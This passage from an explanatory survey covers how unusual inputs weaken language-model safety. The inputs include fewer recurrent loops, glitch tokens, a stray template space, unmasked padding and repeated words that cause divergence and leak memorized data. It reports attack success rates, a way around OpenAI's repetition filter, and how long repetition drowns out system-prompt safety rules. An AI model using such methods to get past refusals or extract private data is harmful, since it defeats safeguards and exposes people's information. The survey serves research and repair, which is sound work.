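The smaller model's result at two loops is the most worrying. The model kept 89% of its math accuracy but helped with harmful requests more than five times as often, and 99.2% of its answers to those requests were coherent. The larger model barely changed at two loops. At one loop, both models also lost a lot of ability, and the filter left only 98 of the smaller model's 260 answers to harmful prompts.

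A second model family showed a similar pattern. Huginn-0125 was trained with an average of 32 loops. The released version was poor at refusing harmful requests, so the researchers gave it standard safety training. It then helped with 3.1% of harmful requests at 32 loops and 19.4% at four loops.

Reducing a model's computation can weaken its math ability more than its refusals. When Azizi and colleagues removed two of the 28 layers from Qwen3-1.7B, an ordinary model, it kept 62.5% of its math accuracy and 89.4% of the difference between its refusal rates on harmful and harmless prompts.

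The Ouro models could still distinguish harmful requests internally when run with fewer loops. A simple classifier reading the smaller reasoning model's internal state scored 0.967 after one loop and 0.986 after four at separating harmful from harmless prompts, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. At one loop, strengthening a direction in that model's internal state associated with refusing raised its refusals of harmful prompts from 32% to 91%, but also raised refusals of harmless ones from 49% to 69%. This suggests that running fewer loops mainly weakens the link between recognizing harm and refusing.

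Wang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe at One Loop, Risky at Another*, found a less regular pattern. They tested Ouro models on four sets of harmful requests, both plain and rewritten by three automated attack methods. They built attacks against each of four depths and tried every attack at all four. The table shows the share of responses that a classifier judged harmful.

| Model and requests | 1 loop | 2 loops | 3 loops | 4 loops |
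|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-1.4B, plain | 25.9% | 39.3% | 26.9% | 24.4% |
| Ouro-1.4B, attacks | 29.9% | 48.9% | 61.8% | 61.1% |
| Ouro-2.6B, plain | 41.1% | 21.7% | 29.6% | 28.3% |
| Ouro-2.6B, attacks | 48.1% | 70.2% | 72.9% | 71.5% |

These models generally became less safe under attack as they ran more loops. This may be partly because running only one loop can leave a model too incoherent to give harmful help or follow an elaborate prompt. Azizi and colleagues found that only 58.5% of Ouro-1.4B's answers to harmful requests were coherent at one loop, whereas Wang and colleagues scored all responses. The studies also used different prompts and judges, and their results differ even at full depth, so their rates are not directly comparable. Both sets of results still show that a safety test at one depth does not reliably predict behavior at another.

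Both teams reduced harmful answers by training at several depths, but their models also refused many harmless requests. When Azizi and colleagues chose the number of loops at random for each training example, Ouro-1.4B helped with only 0.8% of harmful requests at one loop, and its full-depth math accuracy did not change. It also refused 58.5% of harmless requests at one loop, compared with 86.5% after standard safety training. SafeBridge, the method of Wang and colleagues, trains depths two to four together and adds a few parameters for each. It cut the smaller model's average harmful rate under attack from 50.4% to 4.6%, but at two loops the model refused 51.6% of harmless but alarming-sounding requests, up from 7.6%.

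## Rare tokens and malformed prompts

A prompt can take a model outside its training distribution before the model writes anything. This happens when the prompt contains a token that almost never appeared in the training data, or when software makes a small mistake in the format around the user's message.

### How a token goes untrained

Developers usually build a model's vocabulary with byte-pair encoding. The procedure starts from single bytes, finds the pair of neighboring pieces that occurs most often in a sample of text, adds the merged pair to the vocabulary, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches a set size. Developers do this before training the network, often using a different, smaller collection of text. A username that appears thousands of times on one website can therefore get its own token. If the network's training data leave out that website, the network never learns what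 the token means.

*Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) found signs of this mismatch in many models. It confirmed 67 under-trained tokens in GPT-2 XL and 200 in GPT-J, which reused GPT-2's vocabulary but trained on different text. GPT-NeoX 20B, which used a vocabulary built from its own training data, had only 10. OLMo v1.7 7B reused that vocabulary with other data and had more than 170. Byte-pair encoding also leaves fragments in the vocabulary, such as GPT-2's "TheNitrome", a step toward the longer "TheNitromeFan".

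The network represents each token as a list of numbers called an input embedding, which training adjusts when the token appears in a text. If a token never appears, its embedding stays at its starting value, which is usually small, unless training uses weight decay, a common technique that slightly shrinks the weights at every update. In that case the embedding shrinks toward zero. At a learning rate of 0.0001 and a weight decay of 0.1, half a million updates would shrink the embedding to less than 1% of its original length.

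Output embeddings, which determine the logits, behave differently. Every training step lowers the logits of tokens that were not the correct next token. Tokens that are never correct all get similar updates, so their output embeddings end up pointing in similar directions.

An untrained token therefore gives the model almost no information, not even its own spelling. In *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) asked OpenAI's text-davinci-003 about "The Nitrome", and it correctly described a game studio. When they removed the space, the text became a single token, and the model wrote about curry instead.

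Researchers call vocabulary entries that cause such behavior glitch tokens. Interest in them dates from 2023, when Jessica Rumbelow and Matthew Watkins described language models' odd responses to strings such as "SolidGoldMagikarp" in a series of posts listed on the Alignment Forum's *Glitch Tokens* page.

### Finding glitch tokens

Asking a model about every token in its vocabulary is slow, so Land and Bartolo first use the embeddings to narrow the search:

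1. They set aside tokens that ordinary text can never produce and tokens that contain only part of a character.
2. They rank the rest by how untrained they look. If the model has separate input and output embeddings, they use the length of the input embedding, where a short one is suspicious. If it uses one set for both, they measure the cosine distance, 1 − (e · u) / (‖e‖ ‖u‖), between the token's embedding e and the average embedding u of tokens known to be unused. A small distance is suspicious.
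3. They take the most suspicious 2% and give the model repetitive prompts that would make it repeat any normal token. They confirm a token as under-trained if its probability stays below 1% on all of these prompts.

OLMo's training data are public, so Land and Bartolo could check the ranking against how often each token appeared in training, and the two matched closely. Testing the full vocabulary confirmed 191 tokens, 175 of which were in the top 2% of the ranking.

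Li and colleagues found that glitch tokens also cluster in the embedding space. They tested seven chat models, which used three vocabularies with 182,517 tokens in all, and identified 7,895 glitch tokens. Their tool, GlitchHunter, links tokens with similar embeddings into a graph and repeatedly narrows it to suspicious clusters. This cut the number of queries by 73.40% compared with testing every token, but the tool found only 63.20% of the glitch tokens on average.

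Another approach to finding glitch tokens uses entropy, −Σ p log p, which measures how uncertain a model is about its next token. When a model has to repeat a token, the entropy is close to zero for a normal token and much higher for a glitch token. The search uses gradients to estimate which tokens would raise the entropy most, then tests those.

Counts of glitch tokens depend heavily on the definition. Land and Bartolo confirmed 20 under-trained tokens in Llama 2 7B. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *GlitchProber*, asked the chat version to repeat each of its 32,000 tokens and counted 6,425 failures. Most of those tokens probably appeared in training, and the model just handled them badly in that prompt. Findings about glitch tokens in this broad sense may not apply to untrained ones.

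### What happens inside the model

Li and colleagues sorted the models' faulty responses into five types and found that spelling mistakes and random characters were the most common. The Daily Omnivore's *Glitch Token* (2025) gives examples from their study. Llama-2-13b-chat repeated "wurden", a common German verb, as "werden", and text-davinci-003 repeated "SolidGoldMagikarp" as "Distribute".

Zhang and colleagues recorded the internal activity of Llama-2-7B-Chat as it processed such prompts. They examined the attention weights, which set how much each token draws on earlier ones, and the part of each layer that processes each token's state separately. Normal tokens produced mostly low attention weights and tightly clustered states, while glitch tokens produced scattered values for both. The differences were largest in layers 19 to 31, near the output, suggesting that the disturbance grows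 as it passes through the network. In Qwen-7B-Chat, attention weights were mostly between 0 and 0.2 for normal tokens but concentrated between 0.8 and 1 for glitch tokens.

Refusals also depend on these internal states, so a disturbance this large could plausibly prevent a refusal. It could just as easily prevent the model from understanding the request. The measurements don't show which is more likely, because the prompts only asked for repetition.

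### Repair and current models

Newer models still have glitch tokens. *GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) asked ten open models to repeat each token in their vocabularies, spell it and count its characters, and labeled the token a glitch if the model failed any of the three tasks. The rates ranged from 11.86% for Qwen3.8-27B to 19.50% for the older Mistral-7B, with Gemma 4 31B at 13.75%. This definition is very broad, and for 15% to 29% of the labeled tokens, the model failed only the character count. The study also cites user reports of glitches in GPT-6, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.

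These tokens usually do little harm. About 1.9% of the questions in four standard benchmarks contained one, and repairing them changed the result in only 7 of the 489 cases where a repair was available. The tokens matter more when a task depends on the exact string. On three such tasks (answering questions about a name, copying a sentence and completing code), models failed at least one for 70.7% of the sampled tokens.

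An obvious repair is to delete the merge that creates the token, so that the software splits the string into smaller, familiar pieces. But this can break other words. Deleting the merge for "rastructure" in Qwen3.8-27B also split "Infrastructure" into three pieces, and the model then failed the tests on that ordinary word. GlitchPatch, the repair method of Tang and colleagues, leaves the vocabulary alone and changes only how the software encodes the glitch token in a prompt:

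1. For each glitch token, it finds ways to write the same characters using normal tokens, adding no more than eight tokens.
2. It ranks these with a quick estimate and tests up to eight of them in full prompts. Each candidate must pass three basic checks and receives a score:

   fixed / m − 2 × broken / m₊ − 0.02 × added / 8

Here m is the number of scoring prompts, m₊ is how many the model passed with the original token, "fixed" and "broken" count the prompts whose results improved and worsened, and "added" is the number of extra tokens.
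3. It keeps the best candidate if that candidate scores above 0.05 and passes four further prompts.
4. In use, the software swaps in the replacement before the prompt reaches the model, leaving the text unchanged.

This fixed 85.10% of glitch tokens on average and did not change how normal tokens were encoded. About 5% of Qwen3.8-27B's glitch tokens had no usable alternative. Developers must rebuild the list of replacements whenever they change the model's weights. The method also does not help when the model itself writes a glitch token.

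### Do glitch tokens weaken refusals?

Papers often describe glitch tokens as a way around safeguards, but early support for this was indirect. Land and Bartolo make the claim and cite *Coercing LLMs to do and reveal (almost) anything* (Geiping, Shu and colleagues, 2024). That paper's leading examples use a search algorithm to assemble strings that force Llama-2-7B-Chat to return a chosen web address or reveal its hidden instructions. These attacks show what optimizing a whole string can achieve, but they don't measure how often a single glitch token makes a model stop refusing.

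Li and colleagues tested repetition, spelling and length rather than harmful requests. They also began the models' replies with agreeable phrases to keep safety training from interfering, so their results cannot show whether glitch tokens weaken that training.

Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel*. They used glitch tokens to elicit unsafe outputs and found an average unsafe rate of 96.36% across the models they evaluated. Editing the tokens' embeddings, a repair they call GlitchEdit, reduced the rate to 2.87%. They also found that the tokens could cause unsafe behavior in other model families and in commercial systems, and they notified nine providers.

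The GlitchPatch study found a much lower rate. Tang and colleagues wrote 1,000 harmful requests for each of three models (Mistral-7B, Qwen3.8-27B and Llama-3.1-70B) and included a randomly chosen glitch token in each. A judge model rated the outputs. The table shows averages for the three models before and after four kinds of repair.

| Repair | Glitch tokens fixed | Unsafe outputs |
|---|---|---|
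| None | – | 23.4% |
| GlitchProber, adjusts internal activity | 26.3% | 21.2% |
| GlitchEdit, edits embeddings | 59.5% | 8.8% |
| GlitchCleaner, adds a small trained component | 73.3% | 15.6% |
| GlitchPatch, changes the encoding | 86.7% | 6.1% |

The gap between 96.36% and 23.4% may be largely due to the choice of tokens and prompts. The earlier study set out to exploit glitch tokens, while the later one sampled them at random, so 23.4% is probably a better guide to what an arbitrary glitch token does.

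The second experiment did not test the same requests without a glitch token. The closest comparison is GlitchPatch, which gives the model the same text encoded differently. The drop to 6.1% suggests that the token, rather than the wording of the request, caused most of the unsafe outputs. GlitchPatch selects replacements based on repetition, spelling and counting, so the drop did not come from choosing the encodings that produced the most refusals. However, GlitchEdit fixed fewer tokens than GlitchCleaner but prevented more unsafe outputs, so whether a model refuses does not depend only on how well it reads the token.

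In a separate test, the same three models correctly answered 89.4% of simple questions about the ordinary text next to a glitch token, so such a token might weaken a refusal without causing a general breakdown. Still, only about a quarter of the responses to harmful requests were unsafe, although some of the rest may have been confused answers instead of refusals. The evidence for a safety effect is thin, because both direct measurements come from largely the same team.

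### A stray space after the chat template

Even a very common character can weaken refusals if it appears where the training examples never had it. Lin, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *Single Character Perturbations Break LLM Alignment*, discovered this during another experiment, when they accidentally added a space at the end of Vicuna-7B's chat template, just before the model's reply, and the model began answering harmful requests. They then tested 14 open models on 100 harmful requests. The table shows the share of harmful responses for eight of the models.

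| Model | Normal template | Extra space |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 3% | 100% |
| Vicuna-13B | 1% | 72% |
| ChatGLM-6B | 8% | 62% |
| Mistral-7B | 21% | 58% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 22% | 79% |
| Qwen2-72B | 0% | 37% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0% | 3% |
| Llama-2-7B | 0% | 0% |

Lin and colleagues counted any response without a common refusal phrase as harmful. This method can count nonsense as harmful, but when they read 80 responses, they agreed with 74 of the labels. The extra space reduced Mistral-7B's math accuracy only slightly, much less than it reduced the model's safety.

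They trace the effect to the models' pretraining text. Byte-pair encoding usually merges a space with the word after it, so a space seldom appears as a separate token. In a sample of 10,000 web documents, the token after a separate space was a number at least 96% of the time for five of six vocabularies. A model whose prompt ends in a separate space may therefore start a numbered list instead of a refusal. With the normal template, none of the models tested for this began a response with a number. With a space added to the end of the template, Guanaco-7B began with a number on 98% of requests, Mistral-7B on 97% and Vicuna-7B on 82%.

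This fits the evidence that refusals depend on their opening words, but it does not explain every case. ChatGLM-6B never began a response with a number, yet its rate of harmful responses still rose from 8% to 62%.

Llama 2 seems to resist because it normally starts its replies with a space token, so an extra space in the template resembles the usual start of a reply. To test this, Lin and colleagues trained two copies of Vicuna-7B on the same 1,000 examples, adding a space before each reply for only one copy. With a stray space in the template, the copy trained with added spaces gave harmful responses 23% of the time, compared with 99% for the other. It remained vulnerable to stray punctuation.

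The company-run models tested were less sensitive to a space, but other characters could still affect them. Starting the reply with a single digit raised the rate of harmful replies from 0% to 28% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 19% to 58% for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

### Padding tokens that the model should ignore

Software often processes several prompts at once and adds padding tokens to the shorter ones so that all have the same length. An attention mask makes the network ignore the padding. If a programmer forgets the mask, the network can treat the padding as part of the prompt.

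In *Silent Tokens, Loud Effects*, Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues (2025) recreated this error in ten chat models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families by placing up to 128 visible padding tokens before each prompt. Several older or smaller models quickly lost the ability to write. With eight padding tokens, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave an empty answer to the question "Are you a human?", and with 16 it wrote fragments of words and strings of digits. The Gemma models continued to write well.

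The safety results cover only Llama 3.1 8B, which was not among the models whose writing deteriorated badly. The researchers gave it 200 harmful requests and used a safety classifier to judge the answers. The model refused most requests with fewer than 32 padding tokens, but with 128 it gave harmful answers to 77.5% of them, even though it could still write coherently. The experiment did not compare padding with other meaningless text of the same length, so the cause could be either the unfamiliar token or the amount of filler.

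## Repeated words and the loss of the chat format

Even in a correctly formatted prompt, a common word can take a model off-distribution if it appears often enough. In 2023, researchers asked ChatGPT to repeat one word forever. It did so for a while, then abruptly began writing unrelated text, some of it copied from its training data. This switch, known as divergence, starts from repetition that a user requests, unlike the loops that models fall into by themselves.

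### What ChatGPT wrote

In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) asked gpt-3.5-turbo, a model behind ChatGPT, to repeat a word over and over. The model typically did so several hundred times before it began producing other text. Most of that text was nonsense, but some of it matched web pages word for word.

To find copied text, the researchers combined four public training datasets into a 9-terabyte collection and searched it for the model's outputs. They counted a passage as memorized if at least 50 consecutive tokens matched exactly. They chose this threshold after checking news articles written after the datasets. Apart from direct quotations, those articles never shared more than 25 consecutive tokens with the datasets, and the researchers doubled that number to be safe.

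The researchers recovered over 10,000 different memorized passages with $200 of queries. The peer-reviewed version, Nasr, Rando and colleagues (2025), *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models*, reports 27,171 for the same budget. The passages included whole poems, program code, the abstract of a scientific paper and a Bitcoin address, a random string that the model could not have produced by chance. The longest passage, a website's terms of service, was over 4,000 characters long.

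These counts are probably too low, because the collection covers only part of what ChatGPT was likely trained on. When Nasr and colleagues searched the web by hand for 494 outputs, they found copies of 150, while their own collection contained only 70.

When the researchers prompted the model with random snippets from Wikipedia, only 0.02% of the 50 million tokens it generated belonged to a memorized passage. Asking the model to repeat a word raised the rate about 150-fold, to roughly 3%.

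Output that matches training data does not always prove memorization, because a model can also copy text from its prompt. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) asked OLMo 2 32B Instruct to copy passages that appeared in the prompt, and the model behaved the same way with Wikipedia text from its training data and with newer text that was not in it. This objection does not apply to the ChatGPT result, because those prompts contained only an instruction and a repeated word.

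### Memorized text that ordinary tests missed

Nasr and colleagues then tested whether a normal prompt would reveal the same passages. They took the 1,000 longest ones and gave ChatGPT all but the last 50 tokens of each. ChatGPT produced the missing tokens exactly for 3.5% of the passages. In the same test, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a related model that OpenAI had tuned to follow instructions but not to hold conversations, completed 75%.

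ChatGPT itself had generated all of these passages, so its assistant training had hidden the memorized text without removing it. An auditor using only the standard test would have concluded that the model had memorized very little.

The chat format alone, however, could account for much of the gap between 3.5% and 75%. A chat model receives the start of a passage as a user's message, and it has learned to reply to messages rather than continue them. For example, when the researchers asked ChatGPT to continue an unfinished sentence about the number of staff at the BBC, it apologized and said they had not provided the complete information. The experiment cannot separate the effect of the chat format from that of any training against copying, so the gap doesn't show that ChatGPT had learned to protect private data.

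A second experiment supports the conclusion that the memorized text was still there. Nasr and colleagues fine-tuned three chat models to continue a text instead of replying to it, using 1,000 memorized passages that ChatGPT had already output. They then prompted the models with Wikipedia snippets and counted only memorized passages that were not in the fine-tuning data.

| Model | Memorized tokens before | Memorized tokens after |
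|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.08% | 16.87% |
| GPT-4 | 0.60% | 11.35% |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 0.0% | 1.44% |

The Llama base model's rate on the same prompts was 4.11%, so fine-tuning restored only about a third of it. Chat training may have erased some of the memorized text, or the fine-tuning may have been too weak to bring it all back.

### Why the number of tokens in a word matters

ChatGPT diverged only when the word was a single token in its vocabulary. With multi-token words, it either kept repeating the word or replied that doing so would not be productive. Among single-token words, "company" produced memorized text 164 times as often as "know".

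OpenAI did not publish ChatGPT's token probabilities, so Nasr and colleagues measured those of gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct instead. After about 250 repeats of a single-token word, the probability of another repeat fell rapidly from 90% to below 0.1%. For words of two or three tokens, it stayed above 99% even after several thousand repeats.

This collapse is surprising because Holtzman and colleagues had found that each time GPT-2 repeated a phrase, it became more likely to repeat it again. Something must eventually override that tendency when the phrase is a single token.

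Nasr and colleagues suggested that repeating a word many times has the same effect as an end-of-text token. During pretraining, developers join many unrelated documents into one long sequence and put this token between them. The model learns to ignore everything before the token and start a new document. If repetition had a similar effect, the model would ignore the instruction and write ordinary web text.

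They looked for signs of this in LLaMA 7B, whose beginning-of-sequence token plays a similar role. At each position in a repeated text, they compared the last layer's attention query, one of the network's internal vectors, with the vector for that token. The two quickly became similar as the repeats accumulated, which did not happen with ordinary generated text. This supports the hypothesis but does not explain how repetition produces the similarity. LLaMA 7B also did not emit training data when it diverged, so the same effect in ChatGPT remained a guess.

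### How a repeated word resembles the start of a text

Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, found a more detailed explanation, mainly by studying Llama 2 7B. It starts from how attention works. In each attention head, a token collects information from itself and the tokens before it as a weighted average:

output = Σⱼ αⱼ vⱼ

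Here vⱼ is the information from token j and αⱼ is the attention weight on that token. The weights must add up to one, so a head has to put its attention somewhere even when nothing in the earlier text is relevant. In that case, it mostly goes to the first token, which adds little to the result. A first token that gets far more attention than its content justifies is called an attention sink, and models can't write fluently without one.

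The network creates the sink in two stages:

1. The first attention layer marks the first token. Its heads tend to attend to any token other than the current one. The first token has nothing before it and can attend only to itself, which gives it a recognizably different internal state.
2. In the next layer of Llama 2, one or two "sink neurons" respond to this mark by adding very large values to the token's state. Later layers then give that token a great deal of attention.

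The first stage looks for a token with nothing different before it, rather than identifying position directly. A word near the end of a long run of copies almost fits that description, so the network marks the later copies too, and the sink neurons enlarge those copies' states. The copies then draw the heavy attention that normally goes to the first token, and the model stops following the instruction.

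Yona and colleagues prove that the resemblance becomes exact in the limit. Suppose that a prompt has k tokens of instruction followed by n copies of one word, and that each copy offers the same information v. In the first layer, the last copy collects

Σ αⱼ vⱼ (over the instruction) + (1 − Σ αⱼ) v

where both sums cover only the k instruction tokens. If the word stood alone, it would collect exactly v. The two results therefore differ only because the instruction still receives some attention. With n copies competing for attention, no single token can receive more than e^δ / n, where δ depends on how far apart the attention scores can be. This gives

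difference ≤ 2 r k e^δ / n

where r is the length of the longest vector of information any token offers. Doubling the number of copies halves the bound. For example, if a head spread its attention evenly, a ten-token instruction would receive about 17% of it after 50 copies and 1% after 1,000.

The proof extends to later layers because a small change in a layer's input causes only a limited change in its output. As n grows, the state of the last copy approaches that of the same word standing alone, so the model's next prediction approaches the one it would make after that word alone. Positional information does not prevent this in the models the proof covers, because it changes only the attention weights, and any weighted average of identical vectors is that same vector.

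Yona and colleagues measured how many copies real models need, a number the theorem does not give. About 450 copies created sinks in LLaMA 1 7B, 1,000 in Llama 2 7B, 1,200 in Mistral 7B and 4,000 in Llama 3 8B. Some words never created sinks in Llama 2, so other factors also matter.

The same reasoning would explain why words made of several tokens are more stable. When a two-token word is repeated, each token has many copies of the other before it, so it never resembles the start of a text. However, Yona and colleagues found that two different tokens can also create a sink if the same attention head handles both.

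An earlier result is compatible with this account, although it seems at first to contradict it. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) reported that the sink in Llama and Mistral models disappears when the input is one token repeated throughout. It also proved that identical opening tokens all have the same internal state. Every copy therefore becomes a sink, and the attention spreads out among them.

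*It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026) reports measurements that fit this closely. When Llama 2 7B was given 16 copies of a token, the average attention to the first token exceeded 0.2 in 95.9% of attention heads but exceeded 0.3 in only 0.01%. If attention were spread evenly over the copies, this average would be about 0.21. For sequences containing distinct tokens, it exceeded 0.3 in between 83% and 90% of heads. Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen2-7B showed a similar contrast.

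### Switching off the sink neurons

Yona and colleagues tested whether the sink neurons cause the effect by setting the neurons' output to zero. The unusually large internal states shrank for the first token and for the repeated words, and the same happened in LLaMA 1, Llama 3 and Mistral. This is stronger evidence than the similarity Nasr and colleagues observed, because it comes from changing the network and not just watching it.

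Removing the sink entirely could damage ordinary writing, so the researchers designed a patch that keeps the sink at the first token and prevents others:

1. As the model reads a prompt, the software records the sink neuron's activity at the second token, where it is normally low.
2. It overwrites the neuron's activity at every later token in the prompt with this value.
3. It does the same for each token that the model generates.

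The patch had little effect on other abilities. Across five standard benchmarks and three models, score changes ranged from −1.83 to +0.97 percentage points. Mistral's scores fell on all five benchmarks, by 0.48 to 1.11 points.

The evidence that the patch prevents divergence is weaker, because it consists of sample outputs rather than a rate measured over many words. The researchers also did not check whether the patch affected refusals.

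In both explanations, long repetition makes a model behave as if a new text were beginning. Nasr and colleagues proposed that the repeated word comes to resemble a special token that separates documents, whereas under the theorem the last copy comes to resemble the same word at the start of a text. The second explanation has much better support, and it accounts for Nasr and colleagues' measurement if first tokens of all kinds have similar internal states.

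Neither explains why a model that has lost the instruction should recite its training data, which Yona and colleagues say remains unclear. Their main example of a leak, from the open model Pythia 12B, is only a paraphrase of a web page about 3D printing and would not meet the 50-token standard.

In *Retracing the Past*, Ko, Billa and colleagues (2025) gave 500 prompts to Llama 2 70B, each asking it to repeat a token. On 78% of them, the model stopped repeating and produced other text. Before it produced memorized text, its uncertainty about the next token, measured as entropy, rose sharply and stayed high for many tokens. Such a large and long rise usually did not precede meaningless output. The researchers consider this uncertainty necessary but not sufficient for a leak of memorized text.

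This may be because a model that has lost its context has no clear way to continue. If it happens to write the first few words of a memorized passage, the rest becomes very predictable, so the model tends to continue the passage.

### What providers changed and how newer models behave

OpenAI first responded by restricting requests. 404 Media's *Asking ChatGPT to Repeat Words ‘Forever’* reported that ChatGPT had begun to flag such requests as violations of its terms of service. By the time Nasr and colleagues published their study in November 2023, OpenAI was also blocking prompts that repeated a single token many times.

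Breitenbach and Wood (2024), two engineers at the file-storage company Dropbox, soon found a gap in this filter. In *Bye Bye Bye*, they describe filling prompts with thousands of copies of certain two-token strings, which made both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 diverge. They reported this to OpenAI on January 24, 2024. By January 29, OpenAI was also blocking repeated strings of several tokens. It also introduced a time limit for very long responses.

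Breitenbach and Wood's finding is consistent with the stability of multi-token words that Nasr and colleagues observed, because the repetition was in the prompt rather than in the model's own output. When Breitenbach and Wood instead asked GPT-4 to repeat a two-token phrase forever, it repeated the phrase faithfully for over 10,700 tokens before the connection timed out.

Their evidence of memorization is weaker than that of the original study. GPT-3.5 wrote text that closely matched a software tool's documentation, but the four longest matches were 11, 21, 37 and 43 tokens, all below the 50-token threshold. The repeated string also contained the tool's name, which may have led the model to write about the tool. GPT-4 wrote a passage from the Book of Genesis, which appears in many places online.

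Such filters stop known prompts from reaching the model but do not change the model. Nasr and colleagues therefore describe their original method as patched and the general problem of divergence as unsolved.

Google has tested several generations of its Gemini models using 3,750 prompts, 30 for each of 125 single-token strings. Gemini 1.5 Pro diverged in 44% of its responses, and 0.35% of the tokens in the diverged text were memorized from a total of 23 documents. Google's report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) gives divergence rates of about 69% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and Flash-Lite and 59% for the Gemini 2.5 models. About 0.2% of their diverged text was memorized, and the memorized text was often standard code or web content.

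Divergence therefore became more common after Gemini 1.5, while memorized text remained rare. The Gemini 2.5 report also notes that models that did not diverge often refused to repeat the content or misunderstood the request. A model could thus diverge less often because it refuses the task more often, even if it is no more stable once it starts.

### Leaking data and helping with harm

A model that diverges has lost the form of a conversation, since it is no longer answering anyone. It can also reveal private data. Of 15,309 diverged outputs from ChatGPT, 9.5% contained a phone number or email address. Nasr and colleagues used a broader definition that included names, birthdays and postal addresses, and found memorized personal information in 16.9% of the outputs they checked.

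Some of the text was also offensive. An automated tool gave 133 outputs a toxicity score above 50%, which is less than 1% if it scored the same 15,309 outputs. The model was more likely to produce sexual or violent text when the repeated word was explicit. Reciting an unpleasant web page is a failure of safety training, but it is very different from understanding a harmful request and carrying it out.

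Nasr and colleagues describe the diverged ChatGPT as behaving like a base model. This is close to the strong form of the worry, that a chat model reverts to its base model's behavior on unusual trajectories. The style of the text supports their description, but the rates of memorized text complicate it. All 12 open base models they tested also diverged, including Pythia 1.4B in 85.3% of cases and OPT 1.3B in 32.3%. Yet the two Pythia models produced memorized text in fewer than 0.05% of cases, and LLaMA 65B in fewer than 0.14%.

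Divergence cannot be a failure of safety training alone, because base models, which have had none, also diverged in tests. The tests also show that reverting to a base model's behavior is not enough to produce a large leak. ChatGPT probably leaked so much because it had memorized an unusual amount. The researchers speculate that this happened because OpenAI had trained it on the same data many times.

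None of these experiments tested whether a diverged model would still refuse a harmful request. Yona and colleagues' theorem gives some reason to expect that the order of the text matters. If the request comes before a long repetition, its influence fades along with the rest of the prompt, leaving the model nothing to comply with. If it comes afterward, the model processes it as new text, followed by the usual marker that opens its reply, and may well begin a refusal as usual.

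Breitenbach and Wood ran a harmless version of this comparison in October 2023. They placed 16,000 copies of a word between two questions and sent the prompt to GPT-3.5. The model did not answer the first question and apparently answered the second, repeating its one-sentence answer until it reached the length limit.

A model may therefore stop following instructions at the start of a prompt, where companies that build products on these models often put their own safety rules. Earlier work at Dropbox had found that repeated text could have this effect. Refusals that come from safety training are stored in the model's weights, so they do not weaken in the same way when the prompt loses influence.

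## Runaway loops

Models may also repeat the same phrase, sentence or calculation without being asked to, continuing until they reach the length limit. Developers call this failure a doom loop. Ordinary chat models now do this fairly rarely, but models that reason at length before answering do it much more often.

### How a loop sustains itself

Looping is partly a side effect of a useful skill, copying from context. *Circular Reasoning* (Duan, Pang and colleagues, 2026) points to two kinds of network component that earlier research had linked to repetition. Induction heads (Olsson and colleagues, 2022) are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and make whatever followed it more likely. Repetition neurons (Hiraoka and Inui, 2025) are individual neurons that help produce repeated text. Each time the model repeats a sentence, it gives these components another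 example to copy.

Duan and colleagues found that when reasoning models began to loop, their uncertainty about the next token suddenly fell almost to zero. In a 14-billion-parameter model, the internal state at a recurring word such as "But" became nearly identical from one cycle to the next. Simple classifiers using these internal states distinguished looping text from normal text with over 99% accuracy.

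Such certainty leaves almost no probability for the end-of-text token or any other token that would break the loop. If a model repeats a 20-token sentence and gives each token a probability of 99.9%, it has about a 2% chance of leaving the loop in each cycle, so it writes the sentence about 50 times on average. At 99.99%, the average is about 500. With greedy decoding, the model cannot leave the loop until another token becomes the most probable.

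Attention helps to hold the loop in place. Models attend mostly to the first few tokens of a text and to the most recent ones, and in a loop the recent tokens are all repetition. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *LoopGuard*, explain why this pattern is so stable. In many models, position affects the attention between two tokens only through the distance between them. If the text repeats every P tokens, then any two recent tokens have near-copies P places earlier, the same distance apart. This gives

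s(t, i) ≈ s(t − P, i − P)

where s(t, i) is the score that sets how much the token at position t attends to the token at position i. Each cycle therefore has almost the same attention pattern as the last and leads to almost the same predictions.

Deleting entries from a model's key-value cache to save memory can make loops worse. The cache stores the results of earlier attention calculations so the model does not have to repeat them, and some systems delete the entries that have received little attention. In a loop, the repeated tokens receive the most attention, so these systems keep them and delete the varied text that might have helped the model break out. On one set of prompts that Xu and colleagues designed to cause loops, a method of this kind raised the loop rate of Qwen3-1.7B from 93.5% to 99.8%.

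### Why reasoning models get stuck

Pipis and colleagues tested open reasoning models on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a high-school contest. They sampled 20 responses per problem at each of six temperatures from 0 to 1. They counted a response as looping if the same sequence of 30 consecutive words or tokens appeared in it at least 20 times.

Every model looped at low temperatures. With greedy decoding, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model looped in 76% of responses and a 32-billion-parameter version in 37%. Both were distilled, meaning they were trained to imitate text from a stronger "teacher" model. Another distilled model, OpenThinker3-1.5B, looped in 30% of responses, while its teacher, QwQ-32B, looped in 4%. A perfect imitator could not loop much more than its teacher, so Pipis and colleagues conclude that errors in learning are a key cause.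 OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 51% of responses to hard problems and 13% of responses to easy ones.

The researchers took one of the student's looping responses, cut it off just before the final loop and had the teacher continue it, also with greedy decoding. The teacher made substantial progress and did not get stuck. The preceding text therefore did not force a loop, and the student looped because of how it had learned to continue that text.

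One way this can happen is that the useful next step is hard to learn, while an easy alternative leads in a circle. Suppose that at some point in the teacher's text, the teacher takes a useful step 70% of the time and restates an earlier fact the other 30%. The useful step differs from problem to problem, and the student cannot tell which of n candidates is right. Training then leads the student to assign

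P(restate) = p, and P(each candidate step) = (1 − p) / n

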